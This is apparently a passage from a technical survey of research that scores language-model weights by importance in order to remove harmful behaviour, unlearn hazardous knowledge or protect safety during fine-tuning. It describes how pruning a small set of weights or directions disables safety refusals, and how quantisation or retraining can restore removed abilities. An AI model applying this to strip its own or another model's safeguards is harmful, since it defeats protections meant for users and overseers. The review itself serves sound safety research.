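The experiments in the last section tried to locate facts. Other researchers have scored weights by their importance to harmful behaviour, deleted the highest-scoring ones and measured what the model could still do. Others have compared how safety training, harmful fine-tuning and ordinary fine-tuning change a model's weights. The deletion experiments suggest that harmful behaviour is largely separable from useful abilities, while the comparisons suggest that it isn't.

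### The weights behind refusals

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that refusals depend on. They used Llama 2 chat models, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They scored every weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with ordinary answers. They then deleted the weights that scored high on refusals but not on ordinary answers. Orgad and colleagues later used the same set difference.

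In the seven-billion-parameter model, deleting less than 3% of the weights removed almost all refusals. Average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Guessing would score about 37.5% on these tasks, whose questions have two or four options, so a fall to 50% would remove nearly 40% of the model's lead over guessing, though Wei and colleagues call the effect on usefulness mild.

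The comparison with ordinary answers was essential. Without it, deleting the weights that scored highest for refusals still removed the refusals, but accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Many of the weights that matter most for refusing evidently also matter for language in general.

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with directions instead of single weights. For each matrix, they found the output directions that mattered most while the model was refusing, and removed only the part of them perpendicular to the directions that mattered most for ordinary answers. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 directions disabled most refusals and largely preserved accuracy. When they didn't account for the directions used in ordinary answers, removing only the most important refusal direction cut accuracy to 38%.

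### Deleting the weights that produce harmful answers

Suppressing harm requires finding the weights that produce harmful answers, which may not be the weights that control refusals. Orgad and colleagues looked for them in Llama-3.1-8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. They computed signed scores from 412 harmful requests answered by a jailbroken copy of each model, and unsigned preservation scores from 412 ordinary instructions. They used another 100 harmful requests to help choose how many weights to delete.

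The deleted weights made up only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an eight-billion-parameter model. In Llama, the candidates were the 0.004% of weights with the highest importance scores on harmful answers, so the preservation data must have ruled out most of them. As in the 2024 experiment, the raw scores mainly picked out weights that ordinary answers also depend on.

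Orgad and colleagues measured harm with a classifier that scored each answer from 0 to 1 for willingness to comply and for specific, relevant content. This is a stricter test than counting refusals, because an answer that doesn't refuse but contains nothing useful scores low. The models normally refuse harmful requests, so the researchers tested them under several kinds of attack. Under one common attack, with requests from the same collection as the data used to score the parameters, Llama's average score fell from 0.55 before deletion to 0.04 after. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 0.17 to almost zero.

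Deletion reduced harm less on a separate collection of requests under the strongest combination of attacks, which also disabled refusals. Llama's score fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Results also varied by attack. Deletion cut harm by more than 99% in all three models under an attack that used translated requests, but by only 44% in Llama under one that used very long prompts.

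Pruned models usually went back to refusing. When they couldn't refuse, they often produced repetitive or incoherent text on harmful topics. Pruning therefore doesn't seem to redirect the model towards a good answer. It also doesn't erase the underlying information, since fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restores the harmful behaviour.

To test whether different harms share weights, Orgad and colleagues scored weights using examples from one category, such as malware, and tested the model on another, such as privacy violations. They excluded scoring examples that belonged to both categories. Deleting the weights identified from one category substantially reduced harmful answers in almost all the others, even with refusals disabled.

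The weights selected for different harm types also overlapped much more with each other than with those for trivia questions. Trivia is a weak comparison because its answers are a few words long, while harmful answers are often step-by-step instructions. Some of the overlap between harm types could come from this shared instructional format, although excluding weights that matter to ordinary instructions should have removed much of this effect.

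### Controls

Orgad and colleagues compared deleting the selected weights with deleting two other sets of about the same size. The first set was random weights, matched to the selected ones in number per matrix and in distribution of magnitudes. Deleting these had essentially no effect on harm or on ordinary ability. The second set was the next group in the ranking. Deleting it while keeping the top-ranked weights reduced harm, but less than deleting the top group did, and the gap was wider under stronger attacks and in the larger models.

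The random control shows that deleting an arbitrary 0.001% of the weights doesn't work, which was already likely. The next-ranked control is a stricter test, and it shows that the order of the scores contains information. But high scores tend to cluster in certain rows and columns of a matrix, as the gradient formula in the last section implies, and neither control tests whether the exact choice of weights within those rows and columns matters. Deleting random weights from the same rows and columns would test this.

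The selected set is also not unique, at least for refusals. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusals with the 2024 method and with their own signed scores, which required deleting about 2,600 times fewer weights. Deleting either set had similar effects on behaviour, but in Llama the two sets overlapped by only 0.02%. A successful deletion therefore shows that the behaviour depended on those weights, but not that it depended only on them.

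The weights selected for harmful answers are also spread through the network. In Llama, which has 32 layers, Orgad and colleagues tried deleting the selected weights in groups of eight consecutive layers, and no group came close to the effect of deleting them all. In the Qwen models, even half of the layers wasn't enough. Freezing or penalising a narrow band of layers would therefore miss much of what produces harmful answers. For refusals, by contrast, deleting the selected weights in just five to seven consecutive layers worked as well as deleting all of them.

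As another control, Orgad and colleagues tested whether the method can separate any ability from the rest. They scored weights on 1,000 trivia questions and deleted the ones that seemed most important for factual knowledge. In all three models, the ability to give harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy. By contrast, deleting weights for harmful answers reduced harm sharply before trivia accuracy fell much.

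This shows that the method doesn't make every ability look separable, but the two cases aren't symmetrical, because a harmful answer needs facts to be useful while a trivia answer needs nothing harmful. Removing factual knowledge should therefore reduce harm even if the network stores that knowledge separately from harmful behaviour. A fairer comparison would use another way of answering, such as writing in verse, that depends on factual knowledge but isn't needed for it.

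### Collateral damage

General benchmarks fell only slightly after deletion, with the largest loss in following instructions. Questions closer to harmful topics reveal much more damage, as these figures from Orgad and colleagues show:

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-14B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia accuracy | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
| Average accuracy on six reasoning and language tasks | 63% | 58% | 66% | 62% |
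| Benign requests wrongly labelled harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Refusals to explain why a request is harmful | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Refusals of benign financial questions | 2.3% | 70.1% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Answers to those questions with an apology | 0% | 0% | 0% | 73.0% |

Llama became almost useless for ordinary financial advice. The Qwen model usually apologised and then answered. Safety training teaches models to refuse some requests about money, such as those for advice on insider trading, so Orgad and colleagues chose financial questions because they expected the damage to spread to them. They also concluded that some of the deleted weights normally suppress refusals.

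The pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful when the test supplied the opening words of the explanation. Pruning lowered the average score for these explanations, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 4.6 to 4.2 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in Qwen. The models therefore kept most of their understanding, which Orgad and colleagues take as evidence that producing harmful content and reasoning about it rely on different weights. But the ability is effectively lost for a user who can't supply the opening words, so a content moderator would find the pruned models worse than the originals.

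This pattern arises partly because the preservation data contained no safety-related prompts, so it did not protect weights needed for legitimate answers on sensitive subjects. Adding benign financial questions, or requests to explain a danger, might reduce the damage, but it might also protect some of the weights whose deletion reduces harm.

### Safety training and separability

Orgad and colleagues suggest that safety training makes harmful behaviour easier to separate. They varied the number of deleted weights and recorded the largest reduction in harm they could achieve while losing at most five points of trivia accuracy. OLMo-3-7B was especially useful because its developers released versions from each stage of training. The stages include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers; preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers; and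 reinforcement learning.

| Model | Reduction in harm | Reduction with refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | 47.5% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety-trained | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, pretrained only | 93.5% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B, safety-trained | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction training only | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B, pretrained only | 37.1% | not tested |
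| OLMo-3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after preference training | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

The last column matters most. After supervised fine-tuning, deleting parameters mainly made OLMo refuse more often, so much of the effect disappeared when it could not refuse. After preference training, deletion also damaged OLMo's ability to produce harmful answers. Mistral, which had been trained to follow instructions but not explicitly for safety, showed little separation when it could not refuse.

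Qwen's pretrained version was already almost as separable as its safety-trained one. Orgad and colleagues note that the pretrained version also refused many requests, which suggests that its pretraining data contained examples of refusals. That's plausible, but it means the comparison between pretrained and safety-trained models is clear in only some model families.

Each later version in the OLMo sequence had received more training of every kind. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that something other than preference training could have caused the jump, and that only a controlled experiment could isolate the effect of safety training. Their results also varied with model size. Among the Qwen models, they found no separation at 1.5 billion parameters, separation with a significant loss of usefulness at 7 billion, and the best results at 14 and 32 billion.

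If safety training does concentrate harmful behaviour in fewer weights, importance scores will work better on models that are already fairly safe than on models that learned the behaviour in pretraining and never had safety training, where removal is most needed.

### Deleting weights before harmful fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether deleting weights could prevent emergent misalignment. They used datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, each with 6,000 examples. For each dataset, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples and had it answer the prompts from the other 1,000. They used these answers to score the weights, deleted the selected weights from the original model, and then fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

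The aim was to let the model learn the bad advice without becoming broadly misaligned. An answer counted as emergent misalignment if it met the usual alignment and coherence thresholds and was not about the subject of the training data. By this measure, deleting parameters substantially reduced misalignment in all three models and for all three datasets.

For example, when asked how to make quick money, a model trained on reckless sports advice suggested a scam with counterfeit goods and fake reviews. A model that had been pruned before the same training suggested buying cheap goods and reselling them.

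A separate language model rated how strongly the models' answers showed the bad advice in the training data, on a scale from 0 to 10. The models scored at most 0.54 before fine-tuning and high afterwards. Deletion made almost no difference to the later ratings, even on the 1,000 prompts used to calculate the importance scores. So the deletion didn't work by preventing the models from learning the narrow task.

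Deleting the weights found from one dataset usually also reduced the misalignment caused by another, which fits the persona explanation of emergent misalignment. Deleting random weights had no such effect. Deleting the weights for harmful answers to harmful requests helped only occasionally and much less, so a developer would need separate target data for each kind of failure.

The result is encouraging about rerouting, but the test was fairly undemanding. The training data rewarded bad advice on one subject and never directly rewarded bad behaviour elsewhere. Once the easiest way to learn broad misbehaviour was removed, the loss put little pressure on the model to find another. Training directly on harmful answers applies much more pressure, and the behaviour then largely returns.

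The misalignment rate can also fall without the answers getting any better, because answers that become incoherent or shift to the subject of the training data no longer count towards it. Orgad and colleagues chose how many weights to delete by looking for the lowest misalignment rate, and they describe only one set of eight questions for measuring it. If they used those questions both to choose the number of weights and to measure the final results, the reported reductions are probably somewhat too large.

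Deletion did some damage here too. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost a significant part of its coding ability when the scores came from the sports dataset, although coding has no obvious connection with extreme sports.

### Comparing weight changes

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion using a different method. The researchers studied five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. They took the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment training, then used singular value decomposition to rank the directions of this change in each matrix by size. The largest directions form a candidate "safety subspace". The researchers built a second set of candidates from models they had trained only on safe answers.

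They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers. If Δ is the resulting change in a weight matrix and the columns of U are the candidate directions, then UUᵀΔ is the part of the change inside the subspace spanned by those directions, and Δ − UUᵀΔ is the part outside it. Adding only one part to the aligned model shows that part's effect.

If the directions were specific to safety, harmful training should depend on them more than mathematics training does. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, full fine-tuning on mathematics raised accuracy from 47% to 61%. Keeping only the leading quarter of the directions gave 53%, compared with 50% for a random quarter. Harmful training raised a harm score from 1.55 to 2.09 on a five-point scale, while the leading quarter gave 1.80 and a random quarter about 1.66. In both cases, the leading quarter produced a little under half of the full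 effect and a random quarter about a fifth. The leading directions seem to be ones in which any training has a large effect.

The match was less close in Llama 2 7B. The leading quarter of directions accounted for about 40% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 30% for random directions. For harm, the figures were 36% and 10%. The leading directions therefore had a larger advantage over random ones for harm than for mathematics, which hints at some connection with safety in that model.

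The next experiment is closer to a practical defence. The researchers fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the weight change that lay in the candidate subspace. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. Removing the leading alignment directions gave a worse trade-off than removing random directions, because harmfulness fell at a similar rate but mathematics accuracy fell faster.

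The paper also compares the main directions of different weight changes, using a measure that is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. The largest overlap was between harmful fine-tuning and mathematics fine-tuning, although alignment and harmful fine-tuning might be expected to change the same directions because they have opposite effects on safety. In the models trained only on safe answers, mathematics fine-tuning overlapped more with the safety training than harmful fine-tuning did. No single layer separated safety from general learning, and the pattern was the same when the models were trained with a preference method.

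### Can both results hold?

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the two lines of work chose their weights and directions differently. Alignment training teaches a model to follow instructions, give helpful answers and refuse, so the directions in which the weights change most reflect all three. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* did not subtract the directions that ordinary abilities depend on, whereas Orgad and colleagues excluded the weights needed to follow ordinary instructions, which ruled out most of their candidates in Llama.

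The 2024 experiment supports this explanation. Wei and colleagues also worked with linear directions. Removing the most important direction for refusals ruined the model until they excluded the directions that ordinary answers needed. Directions can therefore partly separate what refusals need from what ordinary answers need, if the method compares them with preservation data. The models trained only on safe answers are a partial counterexample, because their weight changes come from narrower data and still didn't isolate safety. But those changes also included what the models had to learn to write fluent answers.

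Deleting single weights can also separate changes that the projections can't. Suppose that one output of a matrix is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where mathematics questions mainly activate x₁ and harmful requests mainly activate x₂. Training on mathematics mainly changes w₁, and harmful training mainly changes w₂. Both changes affect the same output, so a projection onto output directions keeps or removes them together, while deleting w₂ mainly affects the harmful requests.

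Real inputs are unlikely to divide so neatly. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* also compared the models' activations and found that those for mathematics questions overlapped heavily with those for harmful prompts. In some cases, this overlap was greater than the overlap between two sets of harmful prompts.

The two methods also intervene at different points. Deletion damages a behaviour that a finished model already has, and removing a few weights can break a long computation. Projection filters a change that training has spread over a whole matrix, so removing one part of the change may leave enough of it to produce the behaviour. Model size could add to the difference, since Orgad and colleagues found that separation was weak or came with side effects in Qwen models of the sizes used in the projection experiments.

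The deletion results still conflict with the projection paper's general conclusion that safety isn't linearly separable in language models. Deleting a set of weights is a linear projection, because it sets some coordinates of the weight vector to zero and leaves the others unchanged. If deletion separates harmful answers from most useful abilities, then at least one linear subspace does too. The projection experiments support the narrower claim that the leading directions of alignment and safety training don't isolate safety.

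In the deletion results, harmful behaviour is separable from trivia, mathematics and general knowledge, but much less so from benign questions on sensitive subjects. It's also unclear whether weights selected for deletion would work as a filter during fine-tuning. To compare the two methods directly, researchers could reset only those weights after training on the mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, then measure both abilities.

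### Scoring weights by their effect on safety

All the deletion experiments above score weights by how they affect the probability of particular answers. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, instead tried to measure each weight's effect on safety itself. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability that an answer is safe. S is the average of this probability over the model's own answers to harmful requests, and the score of weight i is

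|σᵢ ∂S/∂θᵢ|

where σᵢ is a standard deviation that stands for how far the weight might plausibly move. Text consists of separate tokens, so S has no ordinary gradient. Qi and colleagues replaced each token with a smooth mixture of possible tokens, which lets the gradient pass from the judge back to the model.

Like the Fisher scores, this score ignores sign. The meaning of σᵢ is unclear, because a single weight in a single model has only one value. It presumably describes a group of weights, such as a whole matrix. If so, σᵢ affects how matrices compare, but the ranking within a matrix depends only on the gradient.

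To test the score, Qi and colleagues added random noise to the 1% of weights with the highest scores and counted how many harmful requests the model then fully complied with. For comparison, they did the same with a random 1% of weights and with the top 1% by the absolute weight-times-gradient score.

| Model | No noise | Random 1% | Weight times gradient | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
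| Llama-3-70B | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 21.2% | 47.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.1% | 9.4% | 15.4% | 33.1% |

The new score clearly found weights that the models' safety was sensitive to. Only complete compliance counted, so the noise can't have produced these results just by making the models incoherent. But testing with noise favours the new score, which estimates the effect of moving a weight by a typical amount. Weight times gradient estimates the effect of setting a weight to zero, so a test that deleted weights might have narrowed the gap. The comparison also didn't exclude weights needed for ordinary abilities, which had mattered a lot in the earlier experiments.

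The location of the high-scoring weights depended on the type of model. In dense models, which use all their weights for every token, many were in the middle layers, especially in the matrices that determine what information attention heads pass on. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components, more were in the MLPs of the late layers. A rule about which layers to protect in one architecture may therefore not work in another.

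Qi and colleagues then used the scores to choose which weights to train. They took pretrained models without safety training and taught them to refuse harmful requests, changing only the top-scoring 1% of weights for 100 steps. In Llama-3-8B, compliance with harmful requests fell from 41.2% to 5.2%, compared with 32.7% after training a random 1% and 4.0% after training every weight. Training the selected weights therefore gave nearly all the safety benefit of full training. Results on mathematics, knowledge and coding tests stayed close to those of the original model. Those tests can't detect new refusals of benign questions on sensitive subjects, which caused the worst damage in Orgad and colleagues' experiment.

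Training only the weights with the lowest scores instead protects safety while a model learns something else. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on a harmless task, allowing only the lowest-scoring 10% of weights to change. Llama-3-8B complied with 15.0% of harmful requests before training on mathematics and 15.6% after. Training a random 10% of the weights raised the figure to 26.1%. Accuracy on mathematics improved by about the same amount in both cases, from 71% to 78%.

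This is better protection than Wei and colleagues got from freezing up to two-thirds of the weights, though Qi and colleagues froze more of the model and fine-tuned it only on harmless tasks, which don't train it to give unsafe answers. Harmful data would be a harder test, because training would favour any change to the unfrozen 10% of the weights that made unsafe answers more likely.

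## Importance scores in machine unlearning

Researchers used importance scores to make image classifiers forget training examples before anyone used them to find the weights behind refusals. Machine unlearning tries to turn a trained model into the one that training without certain examples would have produced, without retraining it from scratch. The examples might be one person's photographs or a batch of mislabelled records. The aim resembles suppressing harmful behaviour, but forgetting data is easier in some ways.

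### Dampening specialised weights

*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) adapts the importance scores used in EWC to unlearning. Its method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), assumes that some weights serve general features, such as recognising that a picture contains a person, while others hold memorised details, such as who the person is. A weight probably holds details if it matters far more to the examples to be forgotten than to the training data as a whole.

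SSD starts by computing the diagonal Fisher information of every weight over the full training data, written F_D. The developer does this once and can then discard the data. When a request to forget arrives, SSD computes the same scores over the target data alone, written F_f. It selects weight i if

F_f,i > α F_D,i

and multiplies each selected weight by

βᵢ = min(λ F_D,i / F_f,i, 1)

The constant α sets how specialised a weight must be before it changes, and λ sets how much of its value remains. The upper limit of 1 stops a large λ from making weights grow. The method uses no further training.

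Here is the calculation for three weights, with α = 10 and λ = 1:

| Quantity | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target score F_f | 8 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Full-data score F_D | 0.2 | 4 | 3 |
| Ratio F_f / F_D | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Selected? | Yes | No | No |
| Old value | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| New value | 0.025 | 0.8 | −0.5 |

SSD changes only the first weight. The target examples also depend on the second weight, but so do all the other examples. Lowering α wouldn't make SSD change the second weight, because with λ = 1 a weight that is equally important for both datasets has a multiplier of 1.

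Foster and colleagues chose dampening over deletion so that a weight just over the threshold would be reduced less than an extremely specialised one. At these settings the difference is small. A weight with a ratio of 10.1 loses 90% of its value, while one with a ratio of 9.9 keeps all of it. For a dataset of faces they used α = 50 and λ = 0.1, which leaves every selected weight with less than 0.2% of its value, almost the same as pruning it.

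Using F_D as the comparison limits how large the ratios can be, because the full training data includes the target data. If the target makes up a fraction p of the training data and the scores are averages over examples, F_D is at least p times F_f, so no ratio can exceed 1/p. With α = 10, SSD can't select any weights once the target reaches a tenth of the training data. This rarely matters for requests to delete a few photographs, but it would matter for a model fine-tuned entirely on bad advice, where the target data is all of the fine-tuning data and every ratio is 1.

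### Results and later evaluations

In unlearning, the standard of success is a model retrained from scratch without the target data. Foster and colleagues compared the two on accuracy and on a membership inference attack, a test that guesses from a model's outputs whether it was trained on a given example. These are the results for removing the class "rocket" from a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-100:

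| Measure | Original | Retrained | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on rockets | 80.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy on the other classes | 76.3% | 72.8% | 74.5% |
| Rockets identified as training data | 93.4% | 1.0% | 2.2% |

SSD changed 1.7% of the weights and took two minutes, compared with half an hour for retraining. An earlier method, Fisher Forgetting, adds noise to weights according to their Fisher scores. It took about eight hours on the same task and left the classifier with 1.2% accuracy on the other classes. Selecting a few weights was therefore an advance on disturbing all of them. Foster and colleagues had tuned α and λ on rocket and one other class, but the results were just as good for mushrooms, which they hadn't used for tuning.

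SSD did less well when the data to be forgotten resembled the data to be kept. One test removed pictures of the sea from a broader class. The attack identified 52% of the sea pictures as training data after retraining ResNet-18, but only 22% after SSD, so SSD had made the model forget too much. With a vision transformer, a larger type of classifier, the attack identified 66% after retraining and 82% after SSD, so the model had forgotten too little.

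Another test removed 100 random images from CIFAR-10. The attack's success rate was 75.8% on the original ResNet-18 and 74.2% on the retrained one, so the original model nearly matched the retrained one on this measure before any unlearning. SSD's closeness to retraining on that test is therefore weak evidence in its favour, and SSD also lowered accuracy on the remaining images by about two points.

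*Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024), a follow-up to the SSD paper, examines the method's settings. λ hardly mattered unless it was zero, which deleted the selected weights and noticeably reduced accuracy. The threshold α mattered much more. For the rocket class in CIFAR-100, values from about 10 to 80 worked, but when the same rocket pictures were part of a broader vehicle class, the workable range shrank to between 5 and 25. The classifier lost other abilities when α was below the range and did not forget the rockets when α was above it. An α that suited other classes caused a severe loss of accuracy for the class "baby".

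Schoepf and colleagues therefore proposed setting α automatically. Their rule dampens the weights with the highest ratios, and the percentage of weights to dampen is log(1 + s), where s is the percentage of the training data to be forgotten. With natural logarithms, forgetting 1% of the data means dampening about 0.7% of the weights, and forgetting 10% means about 2.4%. The logarithm reflects an assumption that similar examples share memorising weights, so forgetting ten times as many examples doesn't require changing ten times as many weights.

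The outcome also depends on which trained model SSD starts from. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, trained ResNet-18 75 times per setting, varying only the random seed, and ran several unlearning methods on every copy. They also corrected a fault in SSD's published code that had biased the importance scores. With the corrected code, removing a whole class left an accuracy on that class that varied between copies with a standard deviation of about 21 points. Accuracy on the other classes varied by nearly 10 points. (Both figures are square roots of the average variance.)

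SSD involves no randomness, so repeating it on one trained model gives the same result each time and can't reveal this variation. Lanyon and colleagues estimate that measuring its average accuracy on the forgotten class to within a two-point interval would take about 1,750 separately trained networks. With the published code, forgetting was much more consistent, though accuracy on the other classes still varied by about 11 points. The corrected version used the same α and λ as the original, so some of its inconsistency may come from settings that no longer suit the scores. Either way, the small error bars in the 2023 results don't show how SSD would perform on a new model.

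The most recent comparison, *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026), is even less favourable. It trained a small network on every combination of a set of colours and shapes, each appearing once, and tested 20 unlearning configurations on removing one combination at a time. SSD, at α = 10 and λ = 1, removed nothing. With 256 combinations, the target combination's probability after SSD was 100.02% of its original level, while retraining cut it to 0.03%.

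That result is weaker evidence about SSD than it seems. The original network gives every combination the same probability, and so does a network whose weights are all zero. Removing one combination therefore requires the network to learn an exception, which shrinking weights is unlikely to produce. Luo and colleagues also tuned some of the newer methods for this task but kept SSD's original settings. Their broader finding is harder to dismiss. After the standard 80 training steps, the best approximate method handled only 17% of the 256 requests without disturbing the other combinations too much. With 800 steps, simply continuing to train on the other combinations handled all 256.

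### Overwriting under a protective penalty

*Selective Amnesia* uses Fisher scores to protect weights, as EWC originally did, whereas SSD uses them to choose which weights to weaken. In *Selective Amnesia*, the forgetting comes from training on new examples.

It starts from the Bayesian subtraction described earlier, which lowers the likelihood of the target data while a penalty holds the weights near their old values. This method had two problems with image generators. The generator got worse at drawing everything else as training went on, despite the penalty. Also, training can compute only a lower bound on an image's log-likelihood for these generators, and lowering the bound doesn't necessarily lower the likelihood.

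*Selective Amnesia* avoids the second problem by raising a likelihood instead. The user chooses replacement images for the concept to be forgotten, and training teaches the generator to produce those whenever it receives the concept's name. If q is the distribution of replacement images, c_f the unwanted concept and hᵢ the original value of weight i, training maximises

E_q[log p(x | c_f, θ)] + E_r[log p(x | c, θ)] − (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − hᵢ)²

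The middle term addresses the first problem. It is an average over images of the concepts to be kept. The original generator produces these images before training begins, so the method never needs the original data. In practice, the method replaces both log-likelihoods with their lower bounds, which is safe because raising a lower bound pushes the likelihood up.

A theorem in the paper shows that a generator fitted perfectly to the replacement images gives the old images a lower average log-likelihood than the original generator did. The drop equals the KL divergence between the old and replacement distributions. For example, suppose the concept has two kinds of image, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the replacement makes them equally likely. The average log-likelihood of the old images then falls from −0.33 to −0.69. The theorem assumes that the original generator matched its data exactly,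 and it applies only to the first term of the objective. The full objective has no such guarantee, because the penalty and the replayed images both work against that term.

In the simplest demonstration, a small generator of handwritten digits was trained to forget the digit 0. Lowering the bound directly spoiled the other digits without removing the 0. With random noise as the replacement, the generator produced noise when prompted for a 0 and still drew the other digits. The paper also reports making diffusion models forget classes of photographs, and making Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, forget particular celebrities and nudity. For Stable Diffusion, the replacement could be a realistic but acceptable image.

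This method computes its Fisher scores from images of all the concepts, including the unwanted one. The scores therefore don't identify which weights produce the unwanted concept, and the penalty also resists changes to those weights. Forgetting happens because, for that one concept's name, the new examples affect training more than the penalty does. What the generator learned about drawing a 0, for example, could remain in weights that the name no longer activates.

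### Hazardous knowledge in language models

Recent work on language models tends to find the relevant region of the network by other methods and to use importance scores only in a smaller role within that region. The usual test is WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, where guessing scores 25% on average.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) presents MANSU, a method that addresses the problem that quantisation can undo unlearning. Developers commonly compress a finished model by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few levels (16 in the 4-bit format used in the paper). Unlearning by ordinary gradient steps spreads tiny changes over billions of weights. In the paper's experiments, those changes were 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between levels, so rounding erased most of them and some of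 the hazardous knowledge came back.

MANSU first uses 50 examples to measure how much the connections between components contribute to the hazardous answers, and selects the ten MLP sublayers with the largest totals. It then computes Fisher scores for the weights in those sublayers on the preservation data and freezes the top 1%. It trains the rest to raise the loss on hazardous questions, with a KL term that keeps ordinary answers close to the original model's. Finally, if a weight has moved by less than the narrowest gap between levels, MANSU pushes it further in the same direction until it has moved by that amount.

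So the Fisher scores only protect weights, as in EWC, though this method freezes them instead of applying a gradual penalty. Sadhu and colleagues call the selected region a circuit, but it consists of ten complete MLP sublayers, which hold about 22% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B. The 3.2% they quote is what remains after the later stages.

With MANSU, Llama's accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell by a further 4 points after quantisation, whereas it regained several points with ordinary gradient methods. MANSU kept Llama's MMLU score within 3 points of the original, just outside the paper's 2-point limit.

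The paper says that the last stage guarantees that weight changes survive rounding, but the formula doesn't ensure this. The gaps between levels in this format are unequal, and the formula requires each weight to move only by the narrowest gap. If the levels were 0, 1 and 3, a weight could move from 0.6 to 1.6 and still round to 1. The measured result is therefore better evidence that the changes survive than the guarantee is.

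The last stage also gives some evidence about the freeze. Under the paper's own approximation, with an average Fisher score of 1, moving 3.2% of the weights by the full gap should raise preservation loss by about 4,500 times the permitted amount. That is hard to reconcile with a drop of at most 3 points on MMLU. Either the diagonal approximation fails badly here, or the weights left free have far lower Fisher scores than the assumed average. If a few weights account for most of the total Fisher score, freezing just 1% of the weights could explain much of the discrepancy. A run without the freeze would help to show which explanation is right.

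Sadhu and colleagues compared their chosen sublayers with a random region of the same size. Forgetting was similar in both cases, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that location makes little difference to immediate forgetting. The chosen sublayers scored 1.14, against 0.74 for the random region, on a measure of how much the connections' original contributions had changed. But that measure covers the connections that MANSU had selected, so the chosen sublayers were likely to score higher.

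Das and Roy's method, LOCUS, gives weight-times-gradient scores a similarly limited role. It first chooses modules by swapping activations between matched hazardous and harmless questions, as described earlier. The differences between the paired activations then define a small set of directions for the hazardous capability. LOCUS subtracts whatever these directions share with ordinary text, which leaves a set Q, and replaces each selected matrix W with

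W(I − λQQᵀ)

so that the matrix responds less, or not at all, to inputs along those directions. The last stage, called hardening, runs 100 training steps that raise the loss on hazardous questions. LOCUS removes from each gradient the part that would affect preservation data, and changes only the weights with the highest weight-times-gradient scores.

On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS gave the lowest accuracy on hazardous questions and preserved the most ordinary ability. Das and Roy measure preserved ability by dividing the score after unlearning by the score before on each of five benchmarks, then averaging the results. The last column gives that average, recalculated from the individual benchmark results they list.

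| Method | Accuracy on hazardous questions | Ability kept, as reported | Ability kept, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent on all weights | 39.8% | 87.4% | 79% |
| Gradient difference | 41.3% | 91.2% | 87% |
| Representation-based | 42.9% | 94.0% | 92% |
| LOCUS | 38.9% | 95.8% | 95.8% |

The reported averages for the three rivals are too high, so the real advantage of LOCUS is larger than the paper claims. Its own average of 38.9% is still well above guessing, though the original model's lead over chance shrank by about 63%. That average comes from three separately edited models, one for each subject, so no single model forgot all three. The edits were specific. The model that had forgotten hazardous biology fell from 64.8% to 37.8% on that subject and lost less than a point on the other two.

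In the runs described earlier, editing 5% of the weights instead of 1% reduced ordinary ability more and added little forgetting. But those percentages apply only to the hardening stage, and the projection before it can change every entry of the selected matrices. The projection seems to cause much of the forgetting, since raising the number of hazardous directions from one to eight lowered accuracy from about 52% to 41%. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of what importance scores could achieve alone. Das and Roy found that their selected modules beat random ones when few were selected, but they chose those modules by activation swapping and used the scores only afterwards.

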